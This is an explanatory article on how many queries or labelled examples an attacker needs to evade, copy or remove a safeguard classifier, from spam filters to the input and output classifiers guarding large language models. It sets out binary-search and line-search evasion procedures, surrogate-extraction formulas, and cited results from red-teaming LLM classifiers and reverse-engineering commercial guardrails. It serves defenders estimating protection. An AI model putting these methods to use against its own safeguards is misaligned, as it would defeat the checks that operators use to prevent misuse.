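# How many labelled examples an attacker needs to get past an AI safeguard classifier

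## Safeguard classifiers and what counts as a labelled example

A safeguard classifier is a model that decides whether to allow or block an input to an AI system, website or platform, or an output from it. Email providers use these models to block spam, social platforms to block abusive posts, and AI companies to block requests for help with weapons or computer intrusion. An input together with the decision it received is a labelled example. Anyone who can send inputs to one of these systems and see the results can collect labelled examples, and an attacker can use them to work out what the classifier lets through. The number an attacker needs is therefore one measure of the protection a classifier gives. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models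 until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage.

### Three safeguard classifiers

A textbook spam filter holds a list of words, each with a weight. "Lottery" might count heavily towards spam, "invoice" slightly, and the name of a colleague against it. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, and if the total score passes a fixed threshold, the message goes to the junk folder. Messages that score exactly at the threshold form the decision boundary, the line between what the filter allows and what it blocks. An outsider can't see the weights or scores, but can open an account with the same provider, send a message to that account and check which folder it lands in.

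A content-moderation service classifies text or images for other companies' products. OpenAI's free service returns, for each input, an overall flag (true or false), a flag for each category of harm, such as harassment or self-harm, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. The developer who calls the service decides how to respond, for example by filtering the content, sending it to a human reviewer, or acting against the account that submitted it. Two websites can therefore use the same service with different thresholds, which gives them different decision boundaries. A label from the service is good evidence of what either website will block, but the website may decide differently.

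The filters around a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chat assistants, are more elaborate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one classifier in front of an LLM and another behind it. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the response as the LLM produces it and gives a new score after every token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the score passes a threshold, the system cuts the response off. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers, and describes a replacement that reads each response together with the request behind it. To save computation, a simpler classifier screens exchanges first. It passes suspicious ones on for a closer look and refuses nothing itself. In both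 systems, the user sees a single decision, regardless of which models contributed to it.

Filters of this kind can be the main difference between two products. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. When a Fable classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

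### Thresholds, mistakes and safety margins

A false positive is a harmless input that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it allows. Lowering the threshold for blocking catches more harmful inputs but also blocks more harmless ones, so operators often choose a false positive rate they can tolerate and accept the protection that results. Cunningham and colleagues set early versions of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with a chat assistant. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that their final system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of live traffic, compared with the 0.38 percentage points that the 2025 system added to the refusal rate.

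An operator may also deliberately set the boundary so that the classifiers block many requests that are probably benign. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin", intended to ensure that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material of little use. This inconveniences ordinary users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that at launch in June 2026, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. The company then rewrote the rules for biology and retrained that classifier, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

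The margin affects how one counts successes. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic replied that the technique reached only routine defensive security work, and that it had found several weaker models could do the same things. The attack succeeded if one counts every input that passes, but it achieved very little if one counts only those that also give the attacker something unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the second count, but its comparison with weaker models is the right kind of test. From here on, evasion therefore means finding an input that the classifier does not block and that still serves the attacker's purpose.

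### What an outsider learns from a query

A query is an input that someone sends to the deployed classifier to see its decision. A flagged query is one that the classifier blocks, and the operator can count it against the sender. Under decision-only feedback, the sender learns only whether the classifier blocked the input, and receives no score or reason.

Real systems vary in how close they come to returning only a decision. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score for every category. Anthropic's developer interface is closer to decision-only. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows a blocked request returning a policy category and a one-sentence explanation, but no score. The same documentation distinguishes a classifier's block from a refusal that the LLM writes as ordinary text. Only the block is a decision of the safeguard classifier, so a collector who mixes the two will misjudge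 both. Labels are also noisy when the classifier reads the LLM's output, because the LLM can answer the same request differently each time. The same input may therefore pass once and be blocked later.

An operator can go further and hide the classifier's decision altogether. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 with the Fable 5 safeguards covering requests to help develop frontier LLMs, and reversed course within days of a public outcry. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". The company also said that hidden safeguards could be narrower and quicker to ship. Showing the decision helps honest users understand why their work has stopped, but it also gives attackers labelled examples.

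### Where labels come from

Querying the target classifier is the most direct source of labelled examples, and labels from any other source are only guesses at the target's decisions.

A person can label examples by hand, judging which ones the operator's published policy would forbid. This takes labour and carries no risk of penalty, but a person and a classifier tend to disagree near the boundary, where labels are most useful. Public datasets, such as old collections of spam and legitimate mail, take even less work to use, but they go out of date and reflect the judgement of whoever labelled them.

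An attacker can get labels in bulk from another model, such as a free moderation service or a classifier whose weights anyone can download. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a downloadable classifier that returns a verdict, a policy category and a confidence score for each prompt. Defenders also use models to produce labelled examples. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write both harmful and harmless training examples from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content. OpenAI reports that adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples to an earlier moderation model raised its score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Labels from another model are useful to an attacker to the extent that the model agrees with the target classifier, which is hard to know without sending the target at least some queries.

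### Four ways of learning from examples

In passive learning, the learner receives examples drawn at random. Most of these add little information, because most email is obviously spam or obviously not, and the learner already classifies those emails correctly.

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, usually the ones it is least sure about. This can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. However, an attacker who gets labels by querying the classifier will have roughly half of these queries blocked and flagged, because the uncertain examples lie near the decision boundary.

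Transfer learning means starting from a model already trained on a related task. A model trained on a great deal of text does not need thousands of labelled examples to learn that "free money" and "cash prize" are similar, so it can use its labels to learn the details of the new task.

Fine-tuning, the most common form of transfer learning, means training an existing model further on a small set of new examples. Sharma and colleagues made their classifiers by fine-tuning general-purpose LLMs, and an attacker can fine-tune a model to imitate a classifier or to stop refusing requests.

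### Three meanings of "how many examples"

The question of how many examples an attacker needs has three answers, depending on what the attacker is trying to do.

Evasion requires enough queries to find an input that passes the classifier and still serves the attacker's purpose. Extraction requires enough labels from the classifier's own decisions to train a copy, called a surrogate, on which the attacker can test inputs without querying the real classifier. Removing a safeguard by fine-tuning requires enough training examples to make a model stop refusing. The attacker must be able to train the guarded model, either because its developer has published the weights or because the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. This route may involve no queries to a safeguard classifier, since the attacker supplies the examples.

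The spam filter shows why the numbers differ so much. Suppose the filter has 10,000 word weights, and a spammer's message scores just above the threshold. The spammer can evade the filter by dropping one or two heavily weighted words, and a handful of queries may be enough to find them. Extraction, which means making a faithful copy of the filter, requires getting all 10,000 weights roughly right. Each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so the spammer needs at least 10,000 answers, and in practice several times more.

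This arithmetic doesn't apply to fine-tuning. An LLM has billions of weights, but the attacker doesn't need to determine them. The model already has the knowledge that the safeguard withholds, and its tendency to refuse comes from comparatively shallow training added later. The examples only have to change that tendency, and a few hundred, sometimes far fewer, can be enough.

Evading a classifier can take many queries. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack their classifiers and counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that drew usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Against the older pair of input and output classifiers, the attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries, or about one in 53,000. Anthropic reports one in 198,000 for the final system. That rate is uncertain because it rests on a single success. If the attempts were independent,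 the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between one in 36,000 and one in several million. Even so, these counts are at least four orders of magnitude larger than the spammer's handful of queries, and larger than the number needed to copy many simple filters.

### What moves each number

The attacker's starting point probably has the largest effect on how many labels they need. Someone with a pre-trained language model needs fewer labels for a surrogate than someone starting from nothing, and someone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it without permission. Skill and tools also matter. In the paid programme that Cunningham and colleagues ran against an intermediate version of their system, no participant found a single attack that got nearly full detail on all the target questions. Expert testers outside the programme did find attacks of that general kind, with substantial effort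 and automated tools. A number measured on one group of attackers is therefore at best an upper limit on what a better-equipped group would need.

The amount of information in each answer matters most for extraction. If the spam filter reported its exact score, each answer would give the attacker a sum of weights, and about 10,000 well-chosen queries would reveal every weight. With only the filter's decision, the attacker needs several queries to learn what one score would have revealed. Scores also help with evasion, because the sender can see whether a change brought the message closer to the threshold. They make little difference to an attacker who is fine-tuning a model on their own examples.

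The number of labelled examples an attacker needs can change tenfold or more depending on how precise the attack must be. In the textbook case, cutting a surrogate's error from 10% to 1% takes roughly ten times as many random examples. In evasion, precision depends on what the attacker counts as success. Sharma and colleagues asked their testers for a single method that would get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. No tester got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none got more than six answered with similar detail, though testers did extract some harmful information. An attacker satisfied with one partial answer needs far fewer examples than one who needs a method that always works. Precision also matters in fine-tuning, where an attacker may want a model that complies every time and has lost none of its skill.

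Whether an attacker can collect enough labelled examples depends partly on what happens when a query is flagged. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that total queries is an incomplete measure, because a blocked query can lead to throttling or the loss of an account, while an allowed one has almost no consequences. Their redesigned attacks sent between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flagged queries than earlier ones, though some needed far more queries in total. An estimate for a deployed classifier should therefore give both the total number of queries and the number flagged. Labelling examples by hand, using public datasets or other models, and fine-tuning a model on one's own computer produce no flagged queries.

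## How many labels it takes to copy a classifier

Label complexity is the number of labelled examples needed to train a surrogate to a given error. For simple classifiers, a defender can estimate it by calculation.

The estimate uses two quantities. One is d, the number of features the classifier weighs, which for the spam filter is the number of words on its list. The other is ε (epsilon), the share of inputs on which the attacker will accept a wrong answer from the copy. Suppose for now that the original is a linear classifier, one that works like the spam filter, that the attacker knows this, and that the same input always gets the same decision.

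### Learning from random examples

If a copy gives the wrong label on more than a share ε of inputs, each random example has at least a chance ε of revealing an error. The chance that the copy matches the labels on all n examples is therefore at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about e^(−εn). At ε = 0.01, that chance is at most 5% after 300 examples.

The attacker has to rule out every bad copy at once, however, and there are many of them. The number of different ways in which linear classifiers can label n inputs grows roughly as (n/d)^d. For all the bad copies to fail, εn has to exceed the logarithm of that number, which is d times a logarithmic factor. The passive estimate is therefore

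labels ≈ d/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) gives the classic fuller form, (d/ε)·log(1/ε) + (1/ε)·log(1/δ), where δ is the chance that an unlucky sample leads to a bad copy. The attacker can't do much better with random examples, since *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower bound of order d/ε + log(1/δ)/ε for the same setting.

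### Learning from chosen examples

A filter with a single feature shows what an attacker gains by choosing the examples. Such a filter might block every message whose share of capital letters is above some threshold. If the attacker labels random messages, with shares spread evenly between 0 and 1, then after n labels the threshold lies in a gap about 2/n wide, between the highest allowed share and the lowest blocked one. Narrowing the gap to 0.01 takes about 200 labels. Most of these labels don't narrow the gap, because most random messages fall outside it.

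An attacker who chooses the messages can use binary search, starting with a share of 0.5. If the filter blocks that message, the threshold is lower, so the next message has a share of 0.25. If the filter allows it, the next has a share of 0.75. Each label halves the gap, so seven messages narrow it to 1/128, or about 0.008. Narrowing it to 0.0001 takes 14 chosen messages or about 20,000 random ones.

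The same idea works with d features. The weights that are consistent with the answers so far form a region in d dimensions, and a well-chosen query cuts this region roughly in half. To pin down every weight to a precision of ε, the attacker has to shrink the region by a factor of about (1/ε)^d, which takes d·log₂(1/ε) halvings. The active estimate is therefore

labels ≈ d·log(1/ε), under conditions discussed below.

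Each decision gives at most one bit, so this is also close to the minimum. In practice the constant is small. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite an algorithm by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues that learned linear classifiers with about 2d·log(1/ε) queries.

### A worked example

For a classifier with 100 features and a target error of 1%, the passive estimate is d/ε = 100/0.01 = 10,000 labels. The active estimate is 2d·ln(1/ε) = 2 × 100 × 4.6, or about 920 labels, roughly 11 times fewer. For the spam filter with 10,000 word weights, the same formulas give a million labels if the examples are random, or about 92,000 if the attacker chooses them.

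The passive figure uses a leading constant of 1 and omits the factor log(1/ε), which alone would raise it to 46,000. It also omits the term for the chance of an unlucky sample, which adds only about 300 labels at 95% confidence. In the active figure, the factor of 2 comes from experiments and the natural logarithm is a choice. With base 2, the formula gives about 1,300 labels. Counting bits gives a lower bound of roughly 660.

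The two formulas also measure error differently. In the passive formula, ε is the share of inputs that the copy gets wrong. In the experiments behind the active formula, it is the distance between the original's weights and the copy's, after scaling both to length 1. If inputs are spread evenly in every direction, a distance of 0.01 means that the copy gets about 0.3% of inputs wrong, so comparing the formulas at the same ε somewhat understates the advantage of active learning. If inputs are spread unevenly, there is no fixed conversion. A defender can treat the result as around ten thousand labels for passive learning and around one thousand for active learning.

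The gap widens when the attacker wants a more precise copy. At ε = 0.001, the passive estimate rises tenfold to 100,000 labels, but the active estimate rises only to about 1,400.

### When choosing examples doesn't help

The active estimate holds only if the attacker can find inputs that split the remaining possibilities well. This depends on whether the attacker must pick from a pool of existing inputs, such as a collection of real messages, or can create new ones.

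*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) illustrates the difference with 100 points on a circle and a classifier that is a straight line cutting off exactly one of them. An attacker who may ask only about those 100 points has to try them one by one, since each "allowed" answer eliminates a single candidate. With two or more features, the worst case for a pool is therefore of order 1/ε labels, no better than passive learning. An attacker who can invent points can ask about points far outside the circle, where the line divides the plane roughly in half, so binary search works again.

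*When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) proves that for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, a pool needs nearly as few labels as invented inputs if the data meet two conditions. For every direction from the origin, inputs must be able to occur in that direction or its opposite, and no hyperplane through the origin may contain a nonzero fraction of them. If either condition fails, the pool can need about 1/ε labels where invented inputs need only about log(1/ε). When both hold, the size of the pool in Sharma's method still grows exponentially with the number of features, even for evenly spread data, which rules the method out at d = 100.

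An attacker on a real system can usually invent inputs, but not always the ideal ones. For example, the algebra may require a message in which "lottery" has a value of −3.7, which no real message can have. Chandrasekaran and colleagues raise this problem for classifiers that transform their inputs before weighing them, where a query is useful only if some real input produces the required feature values.

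Some rules take many queries to copy, even when the attacker can make up inputs. Suppose a filter blocks only messages whose share of capital letters falls within a single band one percentage point wide. Wang and Dughmi show that no strategy beats trial and error, so finding the band can take about 100 queries. This helps defenders who write narrow rules only if the attacker starts without a blocked example, and attackers usually have one, the message they wanted to send. Starting from that message, two binary searches find both edges of the band in about 14 queries.

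### VC dimension and the disagreement coefficient

For classifiers that are not linear, the usual replacement for d is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Three points in a plane that don't lie on one line have eight possible labellings, and a straight line can produce all of them. No set of four points allows all 16 labellings; for example, a line can't separate two opposite corners of a square from the other two. Straight lines in a plane therefore have a VC dimension of 3. A linear classifier with d weights has a VC dimension of d if its threshold is fixed at zero and d + 1 if the threshold can move, so the formulas above carry over almost unchanged. For a neural network with billions of weights, the VC dimension is so large that the formulas give far more labels than experiments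 need.

The VC dimension doesn't determine how much an attacker gains by choosing examples. The disagreement coefficient, θ (theta), helps estimate this gain. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) traces it to Hanneke's work in 2007. For a given r, consider all classifiers in the family that differ from the original on at most a share r of inputs. The share of inputs on which at least two of these classifiers disagree, divided by r, gives a ratio, and θ is the largest value of this ratio for any r above ε.

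For the capital-letters filter, every candidate within r has its threshold at most r above or below the true one, so the candidates disagree on a stretch 2r wide and θ = 2. For a filter that flags a narrow band that could be anywhere, the candidates disagree about every input, so θ can be as large as 1/ε, or 100 at ε = 0.01. For linear classifiers on evenly spread data, θ is about 2.5·√d, or 25 when d = 100.

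The coefficient θ matters for a simple strategy from 1994, in which the attacker requests a label only when the remaining candidate classifiers disagree about an input. This takes on the order of θ·d·log(1/ε) labels. With 100 features, that is about 11,500 labels for a 1% error, slightly more than the 10,000 that passive learning needs. For a 0.1% error, it is about 17,000, compared with 100,000 for passive learning. To get down to d·log(1/ε), the attacker needs a more selective strategy that requests labels only for inputs close to the boundary of the current best guess.

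### When the copy can't match the original

An attacker seldom knows what kind of model is behind the decisions. A linear copy of a neural network will be wrong somewhere, no matter how many labels it gets. Let ν (nu) be the error of the best copy in the attacker's chosen family. The attacker can then aim for a total error of ν + ε, where ε is now the excess over that best copy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give these formulas, again up to logarithmic factors:

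- passive: d·(ν + ε)/ε²
- active: θ·d·ν²/ε², to which one should add the labels that the attacker would need even if ν were zero

The ε² appears because the attacker now has to compare copies that are all imperfect. Telling a copy with 10% error from one with 11% is like telling apart two coins with slightly different biases, and halving the difference quadruples the number of tosses needed.

With θ = 25 and ν = 10%, the active formula can give a higher label count than the passive one, and for years theorists could not rule out that active learning was useless in such cases. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) rules this out with an algorithm whose label count has a leading term that does not depend on θ and is always smaller than the passive count, by a factor proportional to ν. The table uses this result for d = 100 and ε = 0.001, sets the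 constants to 1, and adds the 1,400 labels from the exact-match case.

| Error of the best possible copy (ν) | Random labels | Chosen labels | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1,400 | 72 times |
| 1% | 1.1 million | 11,400 | 96 times |
| 5% | 5.1 million | 251,000 | 20 times |
| 10% | 10.1 million | 1 million | 10 times |
| 20% | 20.1 million | 4 million | 5 times |

A mismatch of 1% barely changes the advantage but makes both label counts roughly ten times larger. At larger mismatches, the advantage shrinks to about 1/ν and lowering ε doesn't restore it, whereas with an exact match it keeps growing as ε falls. A sensible attacker with a poor family of copies won't aim for this precision. If the best copy is wrong on 10% of inputs and the attacker accepts errors on another 10%, the formulas give about 2,000 random labels or 560 chosen ones.

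Ben-David and colleagues find that the number of labels needed to copy a fixed rule, which always gives the same answer to the same input, depends on the diameter of the attacker's family of classifiers. The diameter is the largest number of inputs on which two classifiers in the family can differ. If it is a finite number K, the attacker can memorise the labels of inputs already seen and needs about K^(1/3)/ε labels, ignoring the VC dimension and logarithms. If it is infinite, the attacker still needs on the order of 1/ε² labels, even though there is no noise to average out. Linear classifiers over continuous features have an infinite diameter. For a spam filter that checks whether each of 10,000 words is present, the diameter is finite but can approach 2^10,000, so memorising doesn't help there either.

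### Copying as a practical attack

Chandrasekaran and colleagues connected this theory to extraction. They point out that a model thief and an active learner both send inputs, see labels, and try to make a good copy with as few queries as possible. The thief can also send inputs that no ordinary user would, because the hosted model will label anything. Any active learning algorithm that invents its own inputs is therefore also an extraction attack with the same number of queries.

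They tested this on linear classifiers trained on standard public datasets, with decision-only feedback. The largest had 64 features, and copying it to a distance of 0.0001 took 900 queries. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, that would have cost $0.09, which they report was enough for most of their linear classifiers. The bit-counting argument gives a minimum of about 840 queries for this case, so the algorithm was close to optimal. An attacker who received scores would have needed only 65 queries. All these counts assume truthful answers. A later section covers operators who add noise or decline to answer.

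They also copied kernel support vector machines, which draw curved boundaries by comparing each input with stored training examples. Their method trains a rough copy, generates random inputs, gets the classifier's label for the one closest to the copy's boundary, and retrains. It needed between 5 and 224 times fewer queries than a 2016 method by Tramèr and colleagues. These ratios don't test the d/ε formula, because the comparison was with an earlier way of choosing inputs rather than with random sampling. On three of the four datasets, their copy was also less accurate. On a dataset of mushrooms, for example, queries fell from 11,301 to 1,001 and accuracy from 98.5% to 94.5%. The 224-fold saving was on the fourth dataset, of census records, where 48 queries produced a slightly better copy than the earlier method's 10,901.

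Decision trees, which classify by a series of branching tests, were harder to copy. On the census data, the label-only attack took about 244,000 queries. An older attack took about 18,000, but it relied on the service revealing which branch of the tree each input reached.

An earlier experiment shows that an attacker may not need a good copy. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked handwritten-digit classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, using only the labels they returned. They trained a surrogate on those labels, altered images until the surrogate misread them, and sent the altered images to the real service. With 800 queries, the better of their two surrogates for each service led Amazon's classifier to misread 96% of the altered images and Google's 89%. With 2,000 queries, the best rates were 96% for Amazon and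 98% for Google.

The surrogates in these attacks were often mediocre. In the MetaMind attack, one surrogate was trained on a set that began with 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad and grew to 6,400 labelled examples. It read only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, yet MetaMind's classifier misread 79% of the images altered to fool it. Formulas for the number of labels needed to make a faithful copy can therefore overstate what an attacker needs when the surrogate is used only for evasion. Evading a safeguard is harder than this attack was, however. Any wrong digit counted as a success, and the image stayed readable to a person whichever digit the classifier chose. Someone trying to get a harmful request past a filter has to keep the request working, which leaves far fewer changes that would succeed.

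### What the attacker already has

Reports that a model can be copied with few labels don't show how much of the reduction comes from clever queries and how much from the data the attacker started with. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment to separate the two. The simplest attacker had a random subset of the original model's training images or sentences and only sent those in for labels. The comparison attackers had the same data and also sent other queries, such as random noise, unrelated photographs or artificial images built to be informative.

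On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the original model was 95.5% accurate. The simplest attacker built a copy with 79.2% accuracy using a tenth of the training images, and one with 92.1% accuracy using half of them. Extra queries mainly helped attackers who had few images. An attacker with 1% of the training images improved by up to 50%, while one with half of them gained at most 1.4%.

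The researchers then changed the model under attack so that it gave plausible but wrong answers to queries unlike its training data. This removed most of the benefit of the extra queries, and some attackers ended up with a worse copy than they would have had without them. The effect was weaker in a language task, where the unrelated sentences resembled the real ones.

Finally, they trained copies on three kinds of labels for the same inputs: the model's full probabilities, its decisions alone, and the correct labels from the original dataset. The three copies were about equally accurate, so in this setting the model under attack served only as a source of labels, and not always a cheap one. The attack that started with no data needed 20 million queries, which would cost $2,000 at $0.0001 each. Amazon's labelling service would have charged $2,400 to label all 60,000 images by hand.

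The $0.09 attack also started with no data, but it copied a linear classifier, which is easier to do without data. A linear classifier has one straight boundary, so a query anywhere gives information about all of it. A neural network can behave differently on photographs and on noise, so an attacker who doesn't know what realistic inputs look like may use millions of queries mapping regions that don't matter.

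Their paper also questions how much clever selection adds for neural networks. It reports that the best active learning methods on CIFAR-10 improve results by up to 7% when the learner has labels for 5% of the data. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) found gains of only 1–4% over random selection when labels were scarce. Training methods that make more use of each example, by adding altered copies of labelled data or by learning from unlabelled data, produced gains of up to 60%. Adding active learning to these methods still helped a little. The elevenfold saving in the worked example therefore applies to simple classifiers, and a defender should not assume a similar saving for an attacker who would train a neural network as the surrogate.

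An estimate of how many labels an attacker needs should therefore always state what data the attacker is assumed to have. For a spam filter or a filter on chat requests, it is safest to assume the attacker has a lot, because anyone can download collections of spam or harmful prompts. Such an attacker may need few queries without being especially clever, and limiting what each query reveals will help less than it would against someone starting with no data.

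The finding that the model is only a labelling service applies less well to safeguard classifiers. Shafran and colleagues measured how well the copy did the original task and set aside attacks that aim to reproduce a model's exact behaviour. Someone copying a safeguard classifier may care most about the harmful inputs it wrongly allows. Labels from other sources don't reveal those mistakes, so a likely strategy is to get most labels elsewhere and query the classifier only on inputs where its labels might differ.

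### Rare blocks and flagged queries

Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* that they closely copied the guardrails of three commercial language-model systems, with a rule-matching rate above 0.92, for less than $85 in query fees.

Choosing examples instead of drawing them at random reduces flagged queries much less than it reduces fees. Suppose a classifier blocks 1% of ordinary inputs. A useless copy that allows everything would have an error of only 1%, so the worked example's target of ε = 0.01 is far too loose. At ε = 0.001, the copy makes one mistake for every ten inputs the classifier blocks. For 100 features, this takes about 100,000 random queries, of which the classifier blocks about 1,000. Active learning takes about 1,400 queries, of which the classifier blocks about half, or 700. Choosing the examples therefore cuts total queries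 by a factor of about 70 but flagged queries by less than a third.

The attacker could instead sample from a mixture in which half the inputs are harmful, which makes a 1% error meaningful again. The passive estimate then returns to 10,000 queries, but about 5,000 of them are flagged. For the same classifier, the formula can therefore give anything from several hundred to several thousand flagged queries, depending on which inputs the attacker uses to measure error.

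## How many queries it takes to find one input that passes

An attacker needs only one useful input that the classifier allows, and can often find one while learning little about the rest of the decision boundary.

Suppose a spammer has a message that the filter blocks and an ordinary email that it allows, and the two differ by 300 words. Swapping these words one at a time turns the first message into the second, so the filter's decision must change at some step. Binary search finds such a step in nine queries, whether the filter uses 10,000 words or ten million. By comparison, copying the 10,000-word filter took an estimated 92,000 labels.

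A message altered to pass the classifier may end up as a mix of sales pitch and staff newsletter. Serious attacks use most of their queries to keep the message useful, so the number needed depends heavily on how much usefulness the attacker is willing to lose.

### The cheapest input that passes

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) formalizes this trade-off in a definition. Earlier work assumed the attacker knew the filter completely. In this paper, the attacker starts with one blocked example and one allowed example, can send queries, and learns only whether each query is blocked or allowed.

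The attacker also has an ideal input, such as the email that makes the best case for the product, and a cost for moving away from it. In the simplest version the costs of separate changes add up:

cost = a₁·|change in feature 1| + a₂·|change in feature 2| + …

Each a is the cost of changing its feature by one unit. Removing the product's name would have a high cost, and removing "very" would have a low one. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input the filter allows. An attack succeeds if it finds an allowed input whose cost is within a chosen factor of that minimum. It is efficient if the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features.

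Unlike the estimates for copying, the definition contains no error rate and no assumption about which inputs are common. The attacker can be wrong about how the filter treats almost every input, as long as they find one good input. An attacker who doesn't care what the message contains needs no queries, because they can send the allowed example.

### One line search for each feature

Suppose a linear classifier's features can take any value, and changing each feature carries a fixed penalty per unit of change. The attacker can then evade the classifier with the smallest total penalty by changing a single feature. Each change lowers the score by its size times the feature's weight, and adds its size times the feature's penalty to the total. The best feature to change is therefore the one with the highest ratio of weight to penalty, and the attacker's main task is to find it.

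Suppose a filter scores messages on the percentage of letters that are capitals, the percentage of words in coloured type, and the percentage of the page that pictures fill. The weights are 1, 3 and 4, and the spammer doesn't know them. The spammer's ideal message scores 24 points above the threshold. The spammer loses 1 unit of value for each percentage point of capitals or colour removed, and 3 units for each point of pictures, because pictures sell the product.

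The spammer first changes the blocked example into the allowed one, one feature at a time, until the decision flips. This takes at most three queries and identifies one feature that affects the decision, say colour. A binary search on colour then finds a message that barely passes.

Next, the spammer cuts the colour in that message by 10 points, which lowers the score by 30, and raises the capitals until the filter blocks the message again. This takes 30 points of capitals, so a point of capitals weighs a third as much as a point of colour. The spammer then resets the capitals and does the same with pictures. This takes 7.5 points, so a point of pictures weighs a third more than a point of colour. Each measurement is a line search, which means changing one feature until the decision changes, while holding the others fixed.

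Dividing each weight by its cost gives 1 for colour, 0.33 for capitals and 0.44 for pictures. Colour is therefore the best feature to give up, even though pictures have the largest weight. A last search from the ideal message shows that cutting colour by 8 points, at a cost of 8, is enough to pass. Cutting capitals instead would have cost 24, and cutting pictures 18.

Locating a value between 0 and 100 to the nearest 0.1 takes 10 queries, so the four searches and the first step take 43. With 100 features, the same procedure takes about 1,100. Lowd and Meek prove that the procedure can get as close to the minimal cost as the attacker likes, and that each gain in precision adds only a few queries per feature.

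The proof assumes features can take any value, but in practice the spammer could reduce colour only to zero and would then have to cut something else. The attack also needs no fewer labels than copying the filter, since it measures every weight before choosing one and so in effect copies it. Active learning needed an estimated 920 labels to copy a linear classifier with 100 features.

### Words that are either present or absent

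Many spam filters only check whether each word is present. The line search then fails, because a word can't be 40% present, so the spammer can't approach the boundary gradually.

Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores above 10, and its four words weigh 3, 5, 8 and 0.5. The first three can add up to 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 13 or 16, and adding 0.5 never takes a total across 10. The fourth word never changes a decision, so no query can reveal its weight. If the threshold were 11, a message with the words weighing 3 and 8 would score exactly 11, and adding the fourth word would get it blocked. To learn whether a word matters, the attacker may therefore have to find other words whose weights add up to the right total. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as the list of words grows.

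The attacker can still evade the classifier without knowing most of its weights. Lowd and Meek show that if every added or removed word counts equally, an attacker can always find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts with the allowed example and treats it as a list of changes to the ideal message. The attacker then undoes any unnecessary change and looks for a single new change that can replace two existing ones. The search ends when neither step works.

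To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose the best possible message needs 10 changes and the search has stopped at 21. All 21 are necessary, so any 20 of them lower the score by less than the message needs to pass. If those 20 are grouped into 10 pairs, the weakest pair contributes less than a tenth of the required drop. The best of the 10 ideal changes contributes at least a tenth, so the search would have replaced that pair with it instead of stopping. The full proof also covers changes that appear in both the 10 and the 21.

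The guarantee applies only when the spammer minds changing every word equally. It doesn't cover a spammer who would rather lose ten adjectives than the product's name.

### The 2005 spam filter

Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both filters were linear and checked for almost 290,000 features, mostly words. One used naive Bayes, a simple method that was popular for spam filtering, and the other used maximum entropy, which was more common in other text classification. Lowd and Meek set each threshold so that the filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail, which is strict, although they attributed some of that 10% to inconsistent labels.

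The simulated spammer didn't know the filter's features and worked from one of three lists of ordinary English words: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common words in the training mail, or 1,000 random words. Each combination of filter and list had 1,000 runs, each starting from one spam message and one legitimate message.

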